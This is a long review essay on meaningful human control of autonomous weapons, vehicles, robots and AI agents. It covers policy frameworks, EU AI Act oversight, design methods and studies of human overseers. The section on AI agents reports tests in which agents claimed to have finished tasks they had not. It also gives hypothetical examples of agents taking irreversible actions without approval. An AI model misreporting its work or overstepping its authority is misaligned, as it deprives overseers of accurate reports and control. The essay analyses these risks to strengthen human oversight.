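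Engineers can test whether a machine tracks its operator's intentions more easily than whether the operator has the right ones. With an autonomous car, for example, they can change one reason at a time, such as whether the passenger is in a hurry, and see whether the car's behaviour changes, though people still have to agree on how it *should* change.

An operator's intentions are also harder to grade than their knowledge or ability. A test of knowledge can have right answers and a test of ability can be timed, but the right intention depends on the role and on how much weight the operator should give to competing aims. Most supervisors want both safety and punctual deliveries, and when the two don't conflict, nobody can tell which they want more. The proximity scale does not help, because it orders reasons without measuring how strongly anyone holds them.

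The most useful evidence would come from situations in which operators have to give something up to do the job properly. An employer could have the same trained supervisors work some shifts with a bonus for fast deliveries and some without, and compare how often they stopped the robots for pedestrians. If they stopped the robots less often with the bonus, even though they noticed as many pedestrians and had as much time to act, their priorities had probably changed. The employer would have to stage harmless hazards to get enough cases, and keep the supervisors from realising which ones were staged.

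## Rules that set how much human control is required

An employer can test its own supervisors, but lawmakers have to set requirements in advance, without seeing the operators or machines involved. The most detailed proposals concern autonomous weapons, but states have not agreed on binding rules for these. For civilian AI, the European Union has already made human oversight a legal requirement.

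### Informed decisions, enough information and testing

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, started from how armed forces already use weapons. A fighter pilot may have only seconds to decide whether to fire at an enemy beyond visual range, and everything the pilot knows about that enemy comes from sensors and computers. At least 30 countries have defensive systems that can shoot down incoming missiles or rockets without a person approving each shot. Horowitz and Scharre thought states would reject a definition of meaningful human control that outlawed weapons nobody objects to, and that such a definition would miss what is new about autonomy.

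They concluded that meaningful human control has three elements:

1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. Operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful.
3. Developers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that they can control its use effectively.

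Of the three elements, having enough information concerns knowledge, testing and training concern both knowledge and ability, and only the requirement that the decision be conscious concerns intention. A commander who knowingly attacks civilians with a well-tested weapon could meet all three. That makes sense if the aim is to hold the commander responsible, but it means the elements cannot be used to judge whether someone is using a weapon well.

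How much information an operator needs depends on the job. A pilot who bombs a fixed target that lawyers and commanders have already approved does not have to repeat their work. This flexibility suits real operations, but it does not specify how sure the pilot must be that nothing has changed since the approval.

Horowitz and Scharre also distinguish two views of the purpose of a control requirement, without choosing between them. On the first, the requirement helps people obey the existing laws of war. On the second, it is a new law that would prohibit a weapon without meaningful human control, even if the weapon could be used in compliance with all existing laws. The difference matters because a very reliable weapon might need little human control on the first view, whereas better engineering alone could never satisfy the requirement on the second.

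### Five levels of control over an attack

*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) sets a stricter standard. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts that wants limits on autonomous weapons, wrote the guidelines for the UN talks. He adapted the older scales of automation to a single attack and judged each level.

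| Level | Who does what | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable |
| 4 | A program selects a target and a human has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks without a human | Unacceptable |

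Sharkey objects to level 3 because merely approving suggestions encourages automation bias. This verdict is the most surprising, since no attack takes place if the operator does nothing, and so the operator seems to have all the ability they need. The guidelines cite an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings on an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, operators working at level 3 were significantly less accurate.

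Sharkey's example of level 4 is the American Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq War, killing three airmen. (The guidelines date this to 2004, but it happened in 2003.) Sharkey blames the demand for a fast veto, which leaves operators no time for doubt.

One experiment with one interface cannot show that approval always fails. The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is also less sharp than the verdicts suggest. Sharkey warns that operators may simply accept the top item on a ranked list, which would make choosing a target much like approving one. A rule that permitted level 2 would therefore need to regulate how the program presents its list and how long the operator has to study it.

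Sharkey adds that a commander must have full awareness of the target area and a way to abort the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre had already criticised an earlier version of these demands, pointing out that soldiers have lacked perfect awareness since the invention of the catapult and that a thrown rock cannot be called back. Sharkey's demands are more reasonable for weapons that choose targets after launch than for weapons in general, because those weapons, unlike a rock, can pick a new target on the way.

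### Matching the level to the mission

Requiring the same level of human control for all weapons would either outlaw a warship's missile defences or allow too much autonomy in a crowded town. The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini propose if-then rules instead. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, summarises these rules as linking the "what, where and how" of a mission to a form of human control.

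"What" covers the weapon's task, including whether it is defensive and whether its targets have people in them. "Where" covers the surroundings, especially whether civilians may appear. "How" covers features that make the weapon less predictable, such as learning, operating in a swarm or searching for targets over a long period. The "then" part of each rule names one of five levels, which closely follow Sharkey's. Level 1 or 2 is the default, and states would have to agree on any exception.

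Under one sample rule, level 4 is enough if a weapon defends only against objects, not people, and its surroundings are sufficiently structured. In structured surroundings, little can happen that the designers did not expect. Suppose a warship has an automatic gun that can fire at missiles or at small boats.

| | Missiles on the open sea | Small boats in a busy harbour |
|---|---|---|
| Does it only defend against objects? | Yes | No, the boats have crews |
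| Are the surroundings structured? | Yes, no civilians are nearby | No, ferries and fishing boats pass |
| Required level | 4: a supervisor can override the gun | 1 or 2: a human chooses each target |

The rule requires more control in the harbour than at sea, although the gun and its crew are the same in both missions. The sample rule has no "how" condition. If an updated gun could change its behaviour by learning during a mission, Amoroso and Tamburrini would treat that as a reason to require more control, even at sea.

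The rule is harder to apply if the ship is in the harbour but the gun fires only at missiles, because the targets are objects but the surroundings are not obviously structured. Under the default, a human would have to select each missile as a target, which might take too long to save the ship. Israel's Iron Dome raises the same problem because it intercepts rockets over towns. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider such defensive systems acceptable when people use them as intended, so either the sky above a town counts as structured or states need a further exception. "Structured" is still a vague word that states would have to argue about, but it is easier to investigate than "meaningful".

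Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on time and place are so tight that a human has in effect chosen the targets. Their rule would allow firing several missiles at a particular line of tanks, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, but not firing a missile that looks for any suitable target within a marked area. Britain's Brimstone missile could originally only search for targets in this second way, which did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007, the Royal Air Force asked for a modified version that let a person select the target with a laser.

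The levels are meant to preserve three human roles: stopping a malfunctioning weapon before it hits civilians, being legally answerable for an attack, and making the moral decision to take a life. Stopping the weapon requires knowledge and ability. The moral decision comes closest to intention, because an attack has to result from a person's decision. A level cannot secure these roles alone, so Amoroso and Tamburrini would also require weapons to give operators understandable information and reasons, and militaries to teach operators the weapons' limits.

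### What a commander must do before launch

In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022), Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, tried to combine the many competing lists of requirements. Kwik reviewed official statements, reports and academic work from 2013 to 2021 and found five recurring elements. Awareness means understanding the weapon, its surroundings and how they will affect each other. Weaponeering means deciding whether to use the weapon at all. Context control means limiting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The other two, predictability and accountability, result from doing the first three properly.

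For example, a commander might have a munition that can circle for hours and attack any enemy radar it detects. Awareness includes knowing that the munition cannot tell whether a radar is next to a hospital. Once the commander learns this, they could reject the weapon or restrict it to half an hour over empty desert. With that restriction, they can predict fairly well what it will hit. If they release it over a town instead, they know the danger and have made the decision that causes the harm, so a court has grounds to hold them accountable.

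The order matters because a commander cannot choose sensible limits without first understanding the weapon. But Kwik accepts that much tighter limits can make up for poor understanding. This works only up to a point, because a commander who does not know that heavy rain confuses the sensors would not think to restrict the weapon to dry weather. Limits on time and place are safer in such cases because they reduce the harm from faults nobody has thought of.

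Most of the elements met no open opposition in the sources Kwik reviewed. The exception was a live link that lets someone supervise the weapon and intervene after launch, which some sources call essential and others say the law does not require. Kwik includes the link without settling the dispute, so two governments could adopt the framework and still disagree about whether a weapon that nobody can recall is under human control.

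Kwik argues that accountability "follows naturally" once the other elements are in place, which would close the responsibility gap. This is convincing for a reckless commander, but less convincing when a commander checks everything and sets strict limits, and the weapon still kills civilians through an error nobody could have foreseen. The framework identifies who decided to use the weapon, but it does not make that person guilty. Some gap therefore remains, though it may be acceptable, since the same can happen when an ordinary bomb malfunctions.

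Four of the five elements describe what the commander knows and does. Intention gets little separate treatment, though Kwik reviewed a proposal by the lawyer Thilo Marauhn that required both "cognition" and "volition". Kwik relies mainly on the commander's choice of weapon and limits, which a court can examine more easily than the commander's wishes.

### The UN talks and United States policy

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Its members met in Geneva for a review conference scheduled for 16 to 20 November 2026 (Travers, 2026, *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*). The convention's 128 states parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

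The treaty works by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. During the conference, Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, reported that 98 states support one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia.

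According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it will contain or whether it will be binding. According to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026), drafting will continue until 2028, and a group of government experts will recommend whether the text should bind states.

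The UN talks have therefore not produced a binding list of what operators must know, be able to do or intend. In 2019, the treaty's members endorsed the principle that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use force, but it does not specify any of the three components. A more specific 2021 proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people or are unpredictable by design. For other autonomous weapons, it would require human supervision and a power of veto. Predictability helps operators know what a weapon will do, and a veto gives them the ability to stop it. The proposal's main limits do not depend on what the operator intends.

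The Pentagon's 2012 directive 3000.09, a US national policy, deliberately requires human "judgment" instead of "control". Firlej and Taeihagh quote the American delegation's explanation that an operator who only approved a weapon's suggestions by reflex could control every aspect of it but exercise little judgment. The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023 and kept the phrase about human judgment.

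Horowitz and Scharre list several of the 2012 directive's detailed requirements, and Firlej and Taeihagh describe another, about operators' intentions. These requirements can be sorted by component.

| Requirement | Component |
|---|---|
| An interface that trained operators can understand; training and doctrine | Knowledge |
| Realistic tests against enemies who adapt | Mostly knowledge |
| Clear procedures for switching functions on and off; built-in safeties; time limits; protection against tampering | Ability |
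| A weapon that cannot follow its operator's intentions must ask for further input or stop | Intention |

The last requirement resembles tracking. It tests whether the weapon does what the operator intends, not whether the operator intends the right thing. Armed forces deal with bad intentions in other ways, such as discipline and criminal law, so the directive may not need to address them.

The directive also distinguishes between tasks. Its 2012 version allowed human-supervised weapons to defend bases and vehicles with people inside against sudden attacks, but not to select humans as targets. Senior officials could authorise exceptions. A national policy is easier to adopt than a treaty, but the government that wrote it can waive or change it.

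### What the EU's AI Act asks of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems, such as software that assesses job applicants. It does not cover purely military systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops a system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose suitable overseers.

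Sterz and colleagues compared these articles, in the version Parliament approved in spring 2024, with their four conditions for effective oversight.

| Provision | What the overseer needs | Matching conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | To understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(b) | To remain aware of automation bias | Epistemic access, self-control |
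| 14(4)(c) | To interpret its output correctly | Epistemic access |
| 14(4)(d) | To be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, or not use it | Causal power, self-control |
| 14(4)(e) | To be able to intervene, or stop it safely | Causal power, self-control |
| 26(2) | Competence, training, authority and support | Epistemic access, causal power |

In the case of the hiring manager who reviews video interviews, the provider would have to explain that poor sound can lower an applicant's score and provide a way to override the score. The employer would have to train the manager and give them authority to invite the applicant despite a low score. This division of work makes sense because the provider knows the software and the employer knows who will use it.

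The match with self-control is weaker than it appears in the table. A stop button does not help an overseer who is too tired to notice a problem, and a warning about automation bias does not prevent exhaustion. A court might decide that the "support" required by Article 26 includes reasonable working hours, but the provisions in the table do not mention working hours.

Article 14 also requires providers only to *enable* overseers to do these things, and only "as appropriate and proportionate". If an overseer could have understood the system but never read the instructions, the system's design might therefore not be at fault. Sterz and colleagues add that the list mixes a very concrete demand, the stop button, with a vague one, proper understanding. It also covers the system's output but not its input, although the hiring manager needs to know about the bad microphone as well as what a score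 of 41% means.

The largest omission in these rules is intention. Sterz and colleagues find "little direct equivalent" to their condition of fitting intentions, because the law focuses on what people do. The racist admissions officer in their example could understand the software, complete the training and have full authority to override it. Discrimination laws might punish the results, but the oversight rules would not exclude the officer from the job.

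Sterz and colleagues point out that the Act's heavy penalties encourage people to comply. But the fines fall on organisations, so they motivate an overseer only if the employer passes that pressure on. An employer may also create the wrong incentives, for example by judging the hiring manager on how quickly they fill posts.

A law could address this without requiring anyone to determine an overseer's intentions. It could forbid employers from penalising justified overrides, or require a separate overseer when the person using the system has a conflicting goal, much as Baum and Laux suggest. Such rules would not stop an overseer from being malicious, but they would remove some common reasons for well-meaning overseers to neglect the job.

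Compliance will also depend on technical standards. A company that follows the official standards can presume it meets the Act's requirements, but a court may still have to decide whether the oversight was effective. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but many now start in December 2027.

### Should certification replace human control?

Results like those of the Tomahawk experiment can also support an argument against requiring human control. In 2019, Cummings proposed "meaningful human certification" as an alternative, in which regulators would focus on rigorous proof that a weapon works and that the people responsible for it are competent, instead of requiring a human to approve each attack.

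This argument is strong if the rules are meant to save lives. Suppose tests show that a weapon hits the wrong object in four of every 1,000 attacks when an operator approves its targets, but in only one when it works alone. A rule requiring approval would then cause three extra mistakes per 1,000 attacks. Testers can also study thousands of cases without hurrying, while an operator may have ten seconds to decide. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is consistent with this argument, since decisions were most accurate when the AI left participants only one action to choose.

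The main reply is that a certificate is reliable only to the extent that the tests resemble the war. Enemies will look for tricks that the testers did not try, so the error rate of one in 1,000 may not last. A system with a low average error rate can also make mistakes that no human would make. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles.

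Some decisions have no agreed right answer to test a system against. Commanders must weigh the civilian harm they expect from an attack against its military advantage, and that balance can change within an hour. A certificate issued to the system two years earlier cannot reflect that a family has just entered the target building, and it does not establish who is responsible for the attack.

These replies are much weaker for a gun that shoots down missiles on the open sea, where the task is narrow and there are no civilians to consider. Certification could justify less live control there, but it does not justify removing live control in a town. Horowitz and Scharre already require both testing and conscious decisions, and Firlej and Taeihagh count testing as a form of indirect control.

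Cummings's proposal also supports testing the operator and the weapon together. If operators approve nearly every wrong target in realistic trials, their approval should not count as a safeguard. The military should then redesign the task or stop using the weapon for it, because removing the operator would not stop the weapon from selecting wrong targets.

### Who is in control when the work is shared?

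Another objection to every rule that refers to "the operator" is that military control is distributed. Merel Ekelhof, who studies how armed forces choose targets, made this argument in 2019. As Calvert summarises it, people can exercise control without a direct link to the weapon.

An ordinary air strike shows the strength of this objection. Staff select a fixed target, lawyers review it and a commander authorises the attack. Sensors and computers then help the pilot find the target and guide the bomb, and the pilot may see only what they display. If a rule required one operator to have all the relevant knowledge and choose the target personally, this strike would violate it, even though many people made careful decisions about the attack. A rule that covered only the last person in the chain could also leave out the most important decisions. Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human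 control anyway* goes further and recommends tracing human judgment through a weapon's whole life cycle, including its development.

Horowitz and Scharre accept that control can be shared. In their account, each person answers for their own part and may rely on others, but not with "blind trust". Kwik instead puts one person, the "Deployer", at the centre, because someone has to make the final decision to use the weapon. Calvert criticises Kwik's framework for leaving out other people who influence the weapon, although he calls its central figure the operator rather than the deployer. Kwik concedes that many requirements depend on earlier decisions by designers and others.

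Sharing control creates a danger because each person can do their job properly while nobody sees the whole situation. Suppose a planner approves a strike for seven in the morning, knowing that a nearby school opens at eight. Another officer then delays the strike until nine because of fog. The officer doesn't know about the school, and the planner, who does, can't change the new time, so neither can prevent the mistake alone.

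Ekelhof is right that requiring more from the pilot would be a poor remedy, since the pilot might not know about the school either. A better rule would make the approval expire at eight, require the planner to record the reason for that time limit, and send any later strike back for review. It would also name one person who can cancel the attack until the last possible moment, and require everyone else in the chain to report changes to that person.

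## Using the frameworks to design and assess systems

A rule can require somebody to understand an autonomous system and be able to stop it, but a designer still has to decide who that person is, what they see and which controls they get. Researchers have turned several frameworks for human control into methods for making these decisions. Some methods cover everyone from the system's user to the government, while others cover only a single screen or a car's brakes.

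### One framework for any autonomous system

Calvert wanted a framework for meaningful human control that would suit any autonomous system, because most existing ones were too specific to weapons or cars. He used conceptual synthesis, which means taking existing ideas apart and combining the pieces that fit together. He first reviewed how researchers had applied meaningful human control in defence, automated driving and healthcare. After consulting six experts about which related ideas to include, he then compared meaningful human control with five of them, including contestable AI, whose decisions people can challenge throughout its life. He derived nine principles from this material and built the framework on them.

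Two of the principles are the tracing and tracking conditions. According to the other seven, designers should:

- distinguish people close to the machine's operation from people at a distance
- consider the whole system and how its parts interact
- apply the principles both when designing a system and when evaluating it
- keep improving the machine and its users after launch
- involve everyone with a stake in the system
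- make clear how the human and the machine share the work
- build in backups, which the theory of meaningful human control had not covered.

The synthesis shows that earlier work supports the nine principles, but not that they are the right set. Calvert found no explicit framework for meaningful human control in healthcare, so that field had less to contribute. A review that included energy or manufacturing might have produced a different list.

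The framework arranges people, organisations and equipment in three layers around the machine.

| Layer | What it contains | How it affects control |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | The machine, its user and any remote supervisor | They operate the machine or step in |
| Middle | Designers and manufacturers, user training, the surroundings | They shape the machine, the user's skills and the situations both will meet |
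| Outermost | Government, regulators, society | They set limits and press for changes |

Users can gain knowledge and ability from experience, for example by noticing that a delivery robot struggles with wet leaves. Calvert calls this implicit proximal updating, a term that also covers machines that learn as they work. Users can also gain both through explicit distal updating, which is a deliberate change from outside, such as a training course, a software update or a new regulation.

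Training can help drivers pay full attention much sooner when they have to return to driving. In their 2023 work on designing automated vehicles, Calvert and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Shaw and others that compared drivers trained in automated driving with drivers who had only a manual. The drivers with only a manual took almost ten times as long to pay full attention.

A regulator can also change a system indirectly. In late 2020, Tesla began to allow video games on the central screen of a moving car. The games were for passengers, but nothing stopped drivers from playing while the automation was on. The American road safety regulator opened an investigation covering more than half a million cars, and within a week Tesla locked the games in moving cars. Mercedes-Benz found a similar fault in some of its cars, reported it and recalled the cars.

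Calvert presents both kinds of updating as improvements, but either can reduce control. A software change allowed Tesla's games to be played in moving cars, and the robot supervisor loses know-how when an update removes the familiar pause button. A driver can also learn from experience to expect that nothing will go wrong.

Eleven invited experts from research, industry and government raised some of these problems at a workshop described in *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (Calvert and Zgonnikov, 2025). They worried that drivers would trust automation too much and lose their skills. They proposed assessing drivers repeatedly instead of relying on one driving test, and certifying software updates as well as the original car. They also agreed that meaningful human control was essential to solving the problems, but their agreement is weak support for the concept because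 the organisers had opened the workshop with a presentation on why it mattered. The practical proposals make sense even without that agreement.

### Working through the process for a delivery robot

Calvert's process for applying the framework has five parts: identifying the subsystems, examining the process near the machine, examining the process at a distance, working out tracing, and working out tracking. A company designing a pavement delivery robot could use this process to assess its plan to have one remote supervisor for every ten robots.

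The designers first list the subsystems. The robot carries nobody, so the closest layer contains only the robot and its supervisor. The middle layer includes the manufacturer, the training team, pedestrians, kerbs and the mobile network. The outermost layer includes the council and local residents. The list shows that if the network fails, nobody can stop the robot. The designers decide to fit a stop button that passers-by can press, and to make the robot halt when it loses the signal. If it is crossing a road when this happens, it finishes crossing first.

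For the process near the machine, the designers check whether the supervisor can really control ten robots. If each robot needs help every 20 minutes and each problem takes 90 seconds to solve, ten robots would create up to 45 minutes of work an hour. If problems arose at random, the supervisor would already be busy more than half the times a robot needed help. With five robots, that would fall to about a third or less. The designers choose five and make each robot wait safely until the supervisor is free. They also let supervisors learn from experience by replaying difficult cases.

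From a distance, the manufacturer can change the software, the council can restrict the robots and residents can complain. The designers require every supervisor to practise with the new version before an update changes the supervisor's controls. They give the council a way to lower the speed limit on a particular street and arrange a weekly review of complaints and near misses, with an engineer authorised to order changes.

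Tracing involves following the chain of control from the robot to each person and checking what that person knows and can do. The engineers know that low sun blinds the cameras, but the supervisors do not. The designers add this to the training and test whether each supervisor stops a simulated robot in low sun. They also arrange for a shift manager to be available throughout the day. The manager understands the robot's limits and accepts responsibility for its use. If a supervisor does not answer an urgent call within ten seconds, the call goes to the manager.

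Finally, tracking requires the designers to decide whose reasons the robots should respond to. They consult parents, wheelchair users and shopkeepers, then keep the robots away from schools at closing time and prevent supervisors from overriding this to save a few minutes. They can test the result in a simulation by changing one fact at a time, such as whether the school is open. Calvert's framework helps least with this part because it leaves out the technical design of tracking.

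The process is good at revealing gaps, such as the missing stop button, but designers still need measurements of real supervisors and streets to determine whether a supervisor can handle five robots or whether ten seconds is too long to wait. The process also has no separate check on whether the supervisor wants to do the job properly. A bonus for fast deliveries could undermine every decision above, so the designers should examine pay and targets along with the controls.

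Calvert describes the framework as guidance and collected no data to test it. He illustrates it with a short healthcare example, in which doctors approve an AI system's diagnoses and receive an alert when its confidence is low, but he does not report that any hospital used the framework.

### Designing a screen for the person who checks

After identifying the overseer, a designer still has to build an interface for them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports four workshops in which people with experience of marking student work designed oversight screens. Each workshop had three participants, who met for two two-hour sessions. Half of the 12 participants came from computer science and half from psychology.

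In the first session, each participant had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants then discussed how they had worked and what they needed. In the second session, they sketched ideas and built a paper model of their ideal screen. The researchers coded the recordings and looked for common themes.

Most participants started by marking every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They later judged this inefficient, and many found it frustrating or felt useless. One participant had understood the instruction to oversee the AI but returned to old marking habits because the layout of the answers was familiar.

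Some participants then concentrated on answers with zero or full marks, unusual answers, or students whom the AI had narrowly failed. A participant who looked for students at risk of failing unfairly had a better experience than others in the group, who mostly ended up taking marks away.

The participants wanted to understand their role and the AI, contribute something meaningful, and have contact with other people or the AI. The researchers combined these needs with SMART, an existing model of what makes work satisfying, to produce 12 design considerations.

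| SMART characteristic | Design considerations | Example from the workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulating | Variety of skills; meaningful work | Show borderline fails in their own area |
| Mastery | Understanding the AI; understanding the role; feedback | Show how certain the AI is for each type of exercise |
| Autonomous | Choice of when to act; choice of method | Sort answers, or save one for later |
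| Relational | Relationships with colleagues, with the people affected and with the AI | Share odd answers with other tutors |
| Tolerable | Manageable demands; no conflicting roles | Ask the AI to mark again instead of marking by hand |

Most of these considerations concern knowledge, self-control and motivation. They address causal power less well, which the researchers link to the feeling that one's contribution is meaningful. But the drone experiment showed that people can feel they have influence when they have none. Some groups removed the option to correct a mark directly because it tempted them to do all the marking themselves. A tutor who can only ask the AI to mark an answer again has a clearer role but less power, since the AI may repeat its mistake.

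Letting overseers choose what to check has a similar drawback. Checking the answers the AI is least certain about first works well if most of its mistakes are among them, but would miss mistakes it made with confidence. A designer could add a few randomly chosen answers to those being checked to find out how common such mistakes are.

The researchers expect the considerations to apply in fields such as medicine and law. The workshops support them as ideas for designers to think about, but nobody tested whether people using the proposed screens caught more errors. All the participants were between 20 and 32, and they encountered only one kind of marking system in the study.

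### Testing a level of automation against a model driver

Some designs are dangerous to try out on people. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) propose checking such designs mathematically first. HCPS are human-centred cyber-physical systems, in which people work with computer-controlled machines.

A designer can treat each level of automation as a set of actions the machine may take. At a low level, a car might only be allowed to warn its driver, while at a higher level it might also be allowed to brake. The designer then checks whether the machine can meet its goals with those actions, given what the driver might do.

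This requires a model of the driver. The researchers used ACT-R, a computer simulation of human thinking that runs in steps of about a twentieth of a second. The simulated driver follows another car along a single lane and adjusts the acceleration according to the time headway, which is the gap to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed. For example, a gap of 30 metres at 20 metres per second is a headway of 1.5 seconds. The rule is

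Δa = k₁ Δthw + k₂ (thw − thw_follow) Δt

Here *a* is the acceleration, *thw* is the headway, *thw_follow* is the headway the driver wants, and Δ means the change over a short time. The first part responds to changes in the headway, and the second moves it towards *thw_follow*. The constants k₁ and k₂ set the strength of each part.

The full simulation is too complex to analyse directly. A learning program therefore feeds it many sequences of headways, records its responses and builds a simpler model that behaves the same way. It then compares the two on random sequences and corrects the simpler model wherever they differ. The final model has 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each of four headway levels in each state.

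Software then treats the situation as a game. The machine chooses among its permitted actions but cannot control the driver, the car in front or errors in the sensors. A winning strategy meets the goals in every case the model allows. Here, the main goal was for the following car not to reach the position of the car in front before arriving at its destination. If no winning strategy exists, the designer has to give the machine another action, such as braking, or obtain a better model of the driver.

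The software found a strategy with three modes. Normally the driver has full control. If the headway or the predicted time to a collision falls below a warning threshold, the driver gets a hint, and if either falls below a lower threshold, the car brakes.

Giving the machine more actions can never make such a game harder for it to win. If safety were the only goal, a designer could therefore let the machine do everything. Hajnorouzi and colleagues avoid this by adding a rule that the machine may intervene only when there is a serious hazard. To make the car serve the driver's other intentions, a designer would have to write those into the goals too.

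Even simulation results need checking. In the published extract from one run, the car's acceleration differs from the one the driver chose at two of the three moments listed as entirely normal. At one of those moments, the driver wanted to slow down but the car sped up. The two values may come from slightly different times, but as printed they do not match the rule that the driver has full control in this mode.

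A winning strategy also guarantees safety only if real drivers behave like the model. Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe a way to improve the model whenever a strategy fails in the full simulation, but they did not apply it in this study. They also tested no human drivers and left for later work a comparison of different levels of automation under the same goals. For now, the method is most useful for rejecting designs, such as a car that can only give warnings and cannot keep a plausible model driver safe.

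### Overseeing AI agents before and after they act

An AI agent that writes emails and books meetings is harder to model, because there is no short list of things it might do. Baum and colleagues start from Thomas Sheridan's account of supervising automation, in which supervisors plan a task, teach the machine what to do, monitor it, intervene when necessary and learn for next time. Monitoring is the weak point, because people's attention drifts and checking every message would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

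Baum and colleagues therefore move most of the overseer's effort to before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, the overseer writes what they call a normative agenda. For the research leader's agent, it might contain:

- purposes, such as answering routine emails and arranging meetings
- limits on what the agent is authorised to do, such as never sending unpublished work outside the group
- considerations for unclear cases, such as the leader's duty to supervise students
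- conditions for asking a human, such as an unfamiliar request or high stakes.

Afterwards, the leader inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda. Inspection has to cover patterns as well as single actions. In one of the paper's examples, the agent has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week it mostly turns away students, because their requests tend to arrive at short notice. The leader would see this pattern in a count of refusals by type of person, but might not see it in any one email.

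This arrangement can fail at four points. The leader may forget to mention students, the software may be unable to represent the instruction, the agent may not follow it, or the leader may not read the records. An assessor who knows which failure occurred knows whether to examine the leader or the supplier first.

The software has to express reasons and exceptions, keep records that a person can read, and apply revisions quickly and reliably. Baum and colleagues argue that people should wait to deploy high-risk agents that cannot meet these demands.

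*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues instead that people need to supervise agents while they work, because reviewing outputs does not reliably reveal agents' errors and nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) provides evidence for the concern about reviewing. Its 36 participants oversaw coding agents. They tested the code and looked at what it produced, but did not gather the evidence that could have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

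The two positions are closer than they sound. Baum and colleagues want their approach to add to live intervention, not replace it, and the agenda specifies when the agent must bring a human back in. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers already combine the methods by setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with agents, watching and interrupting them, and reviewing the results. The disagreement is over whether an overseer who doesn't yet know what will go wrong can write good conditions for when the agent should ask a human. That seems feasible for a familiar office task, but much less so for a new kind of project.

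Specification and inspection still require knowledge, ability and the right intentions, but at different times from live monitoring. The overseer must know their own priorities well enough to write them down, and must also know which accounts and tools the agent can use and what evidence would reveal a failure. For example, to check that the agent has booked a room, the leader should look at the booking system rather than the agent's report. Baum and colleagues cite tests in which agents said they had finished tasks when they had not.

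The overseer must also be able to act on what they find. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), this requires being able to inspect evidence, reject or change a plan, pause the agent, withdraw its access and restore a safe state. If the agent does something irreversible before asking, the person has only been notified. The leader can correct a wrongly declined meeting the next day but cannot recall a manuscript that a rival has read, so the agent should need approval before sending a manuscript.

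Lack of time also restricts the overseer's ability. Suppose the agent handles 320 items a day. Checking each for 30 seconds would take two hours and 40 minutes. If the leader instead checks 20 at random and one item in 100 contains a mistake, they have only an 18% chance of seeing a mistake that day, and about 63% over five days. Random checks are therefore reasonable for finding common, minor faults, but rare, serious ones need a limit or an approval step.

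Intention requires the overseer to keep inspecting when everything seems fine and to be willing to change the agenda. This is harder when a fault is convenient. If an agent turns students away, the leader has a quieter week and may not be eager to look into it. Baum and colleagues warn of "oversight theatre", in which people keep agendas and inspection records that change nothing. An assessor could look for it by checking whether the agenda changed after an inspection found a problem.

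Baum and colleagues support this approach with a philosophical argument and did not test it on overseers. They consider one person overseeing one or more agents, but not agents that negotiate with each other or groups of people who share oversight.

### Does using a framework lead to better control?

None of these works compares systems built using a framework with similar systems built without one, so they don't show whether following Calvert's process, the 12 design considerations or a normative agenda would prevent accidents.

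The closest evidence is about individual measures. The driver-training experiment suggests that training helps people return to driving, but it measured attention rather than crashes, and a company could provide the same training without any framework. In the field study of tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant, a redesigned screen made the work more stimulating, but nobody measured how many errors the tutors caught.

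Calvert and colleagues also draw lessons from other kinds of transport. Unmanned aircraft have had about 100 times as many accidents, relative to their use, as piloted general aircraft, and they attribute this mainly to badly designed controls and displays. Automated metros have no known major accidents caused primarily by automation failure. Their tracks are separate from other traffic, and staff monitor them from control rooms. These records are evidence that careful design and simple surroundings improve safety. They do not test the framework, because its developers derived it partly from such lessons, and because metros differ from unmanned aircraft in many other ways.

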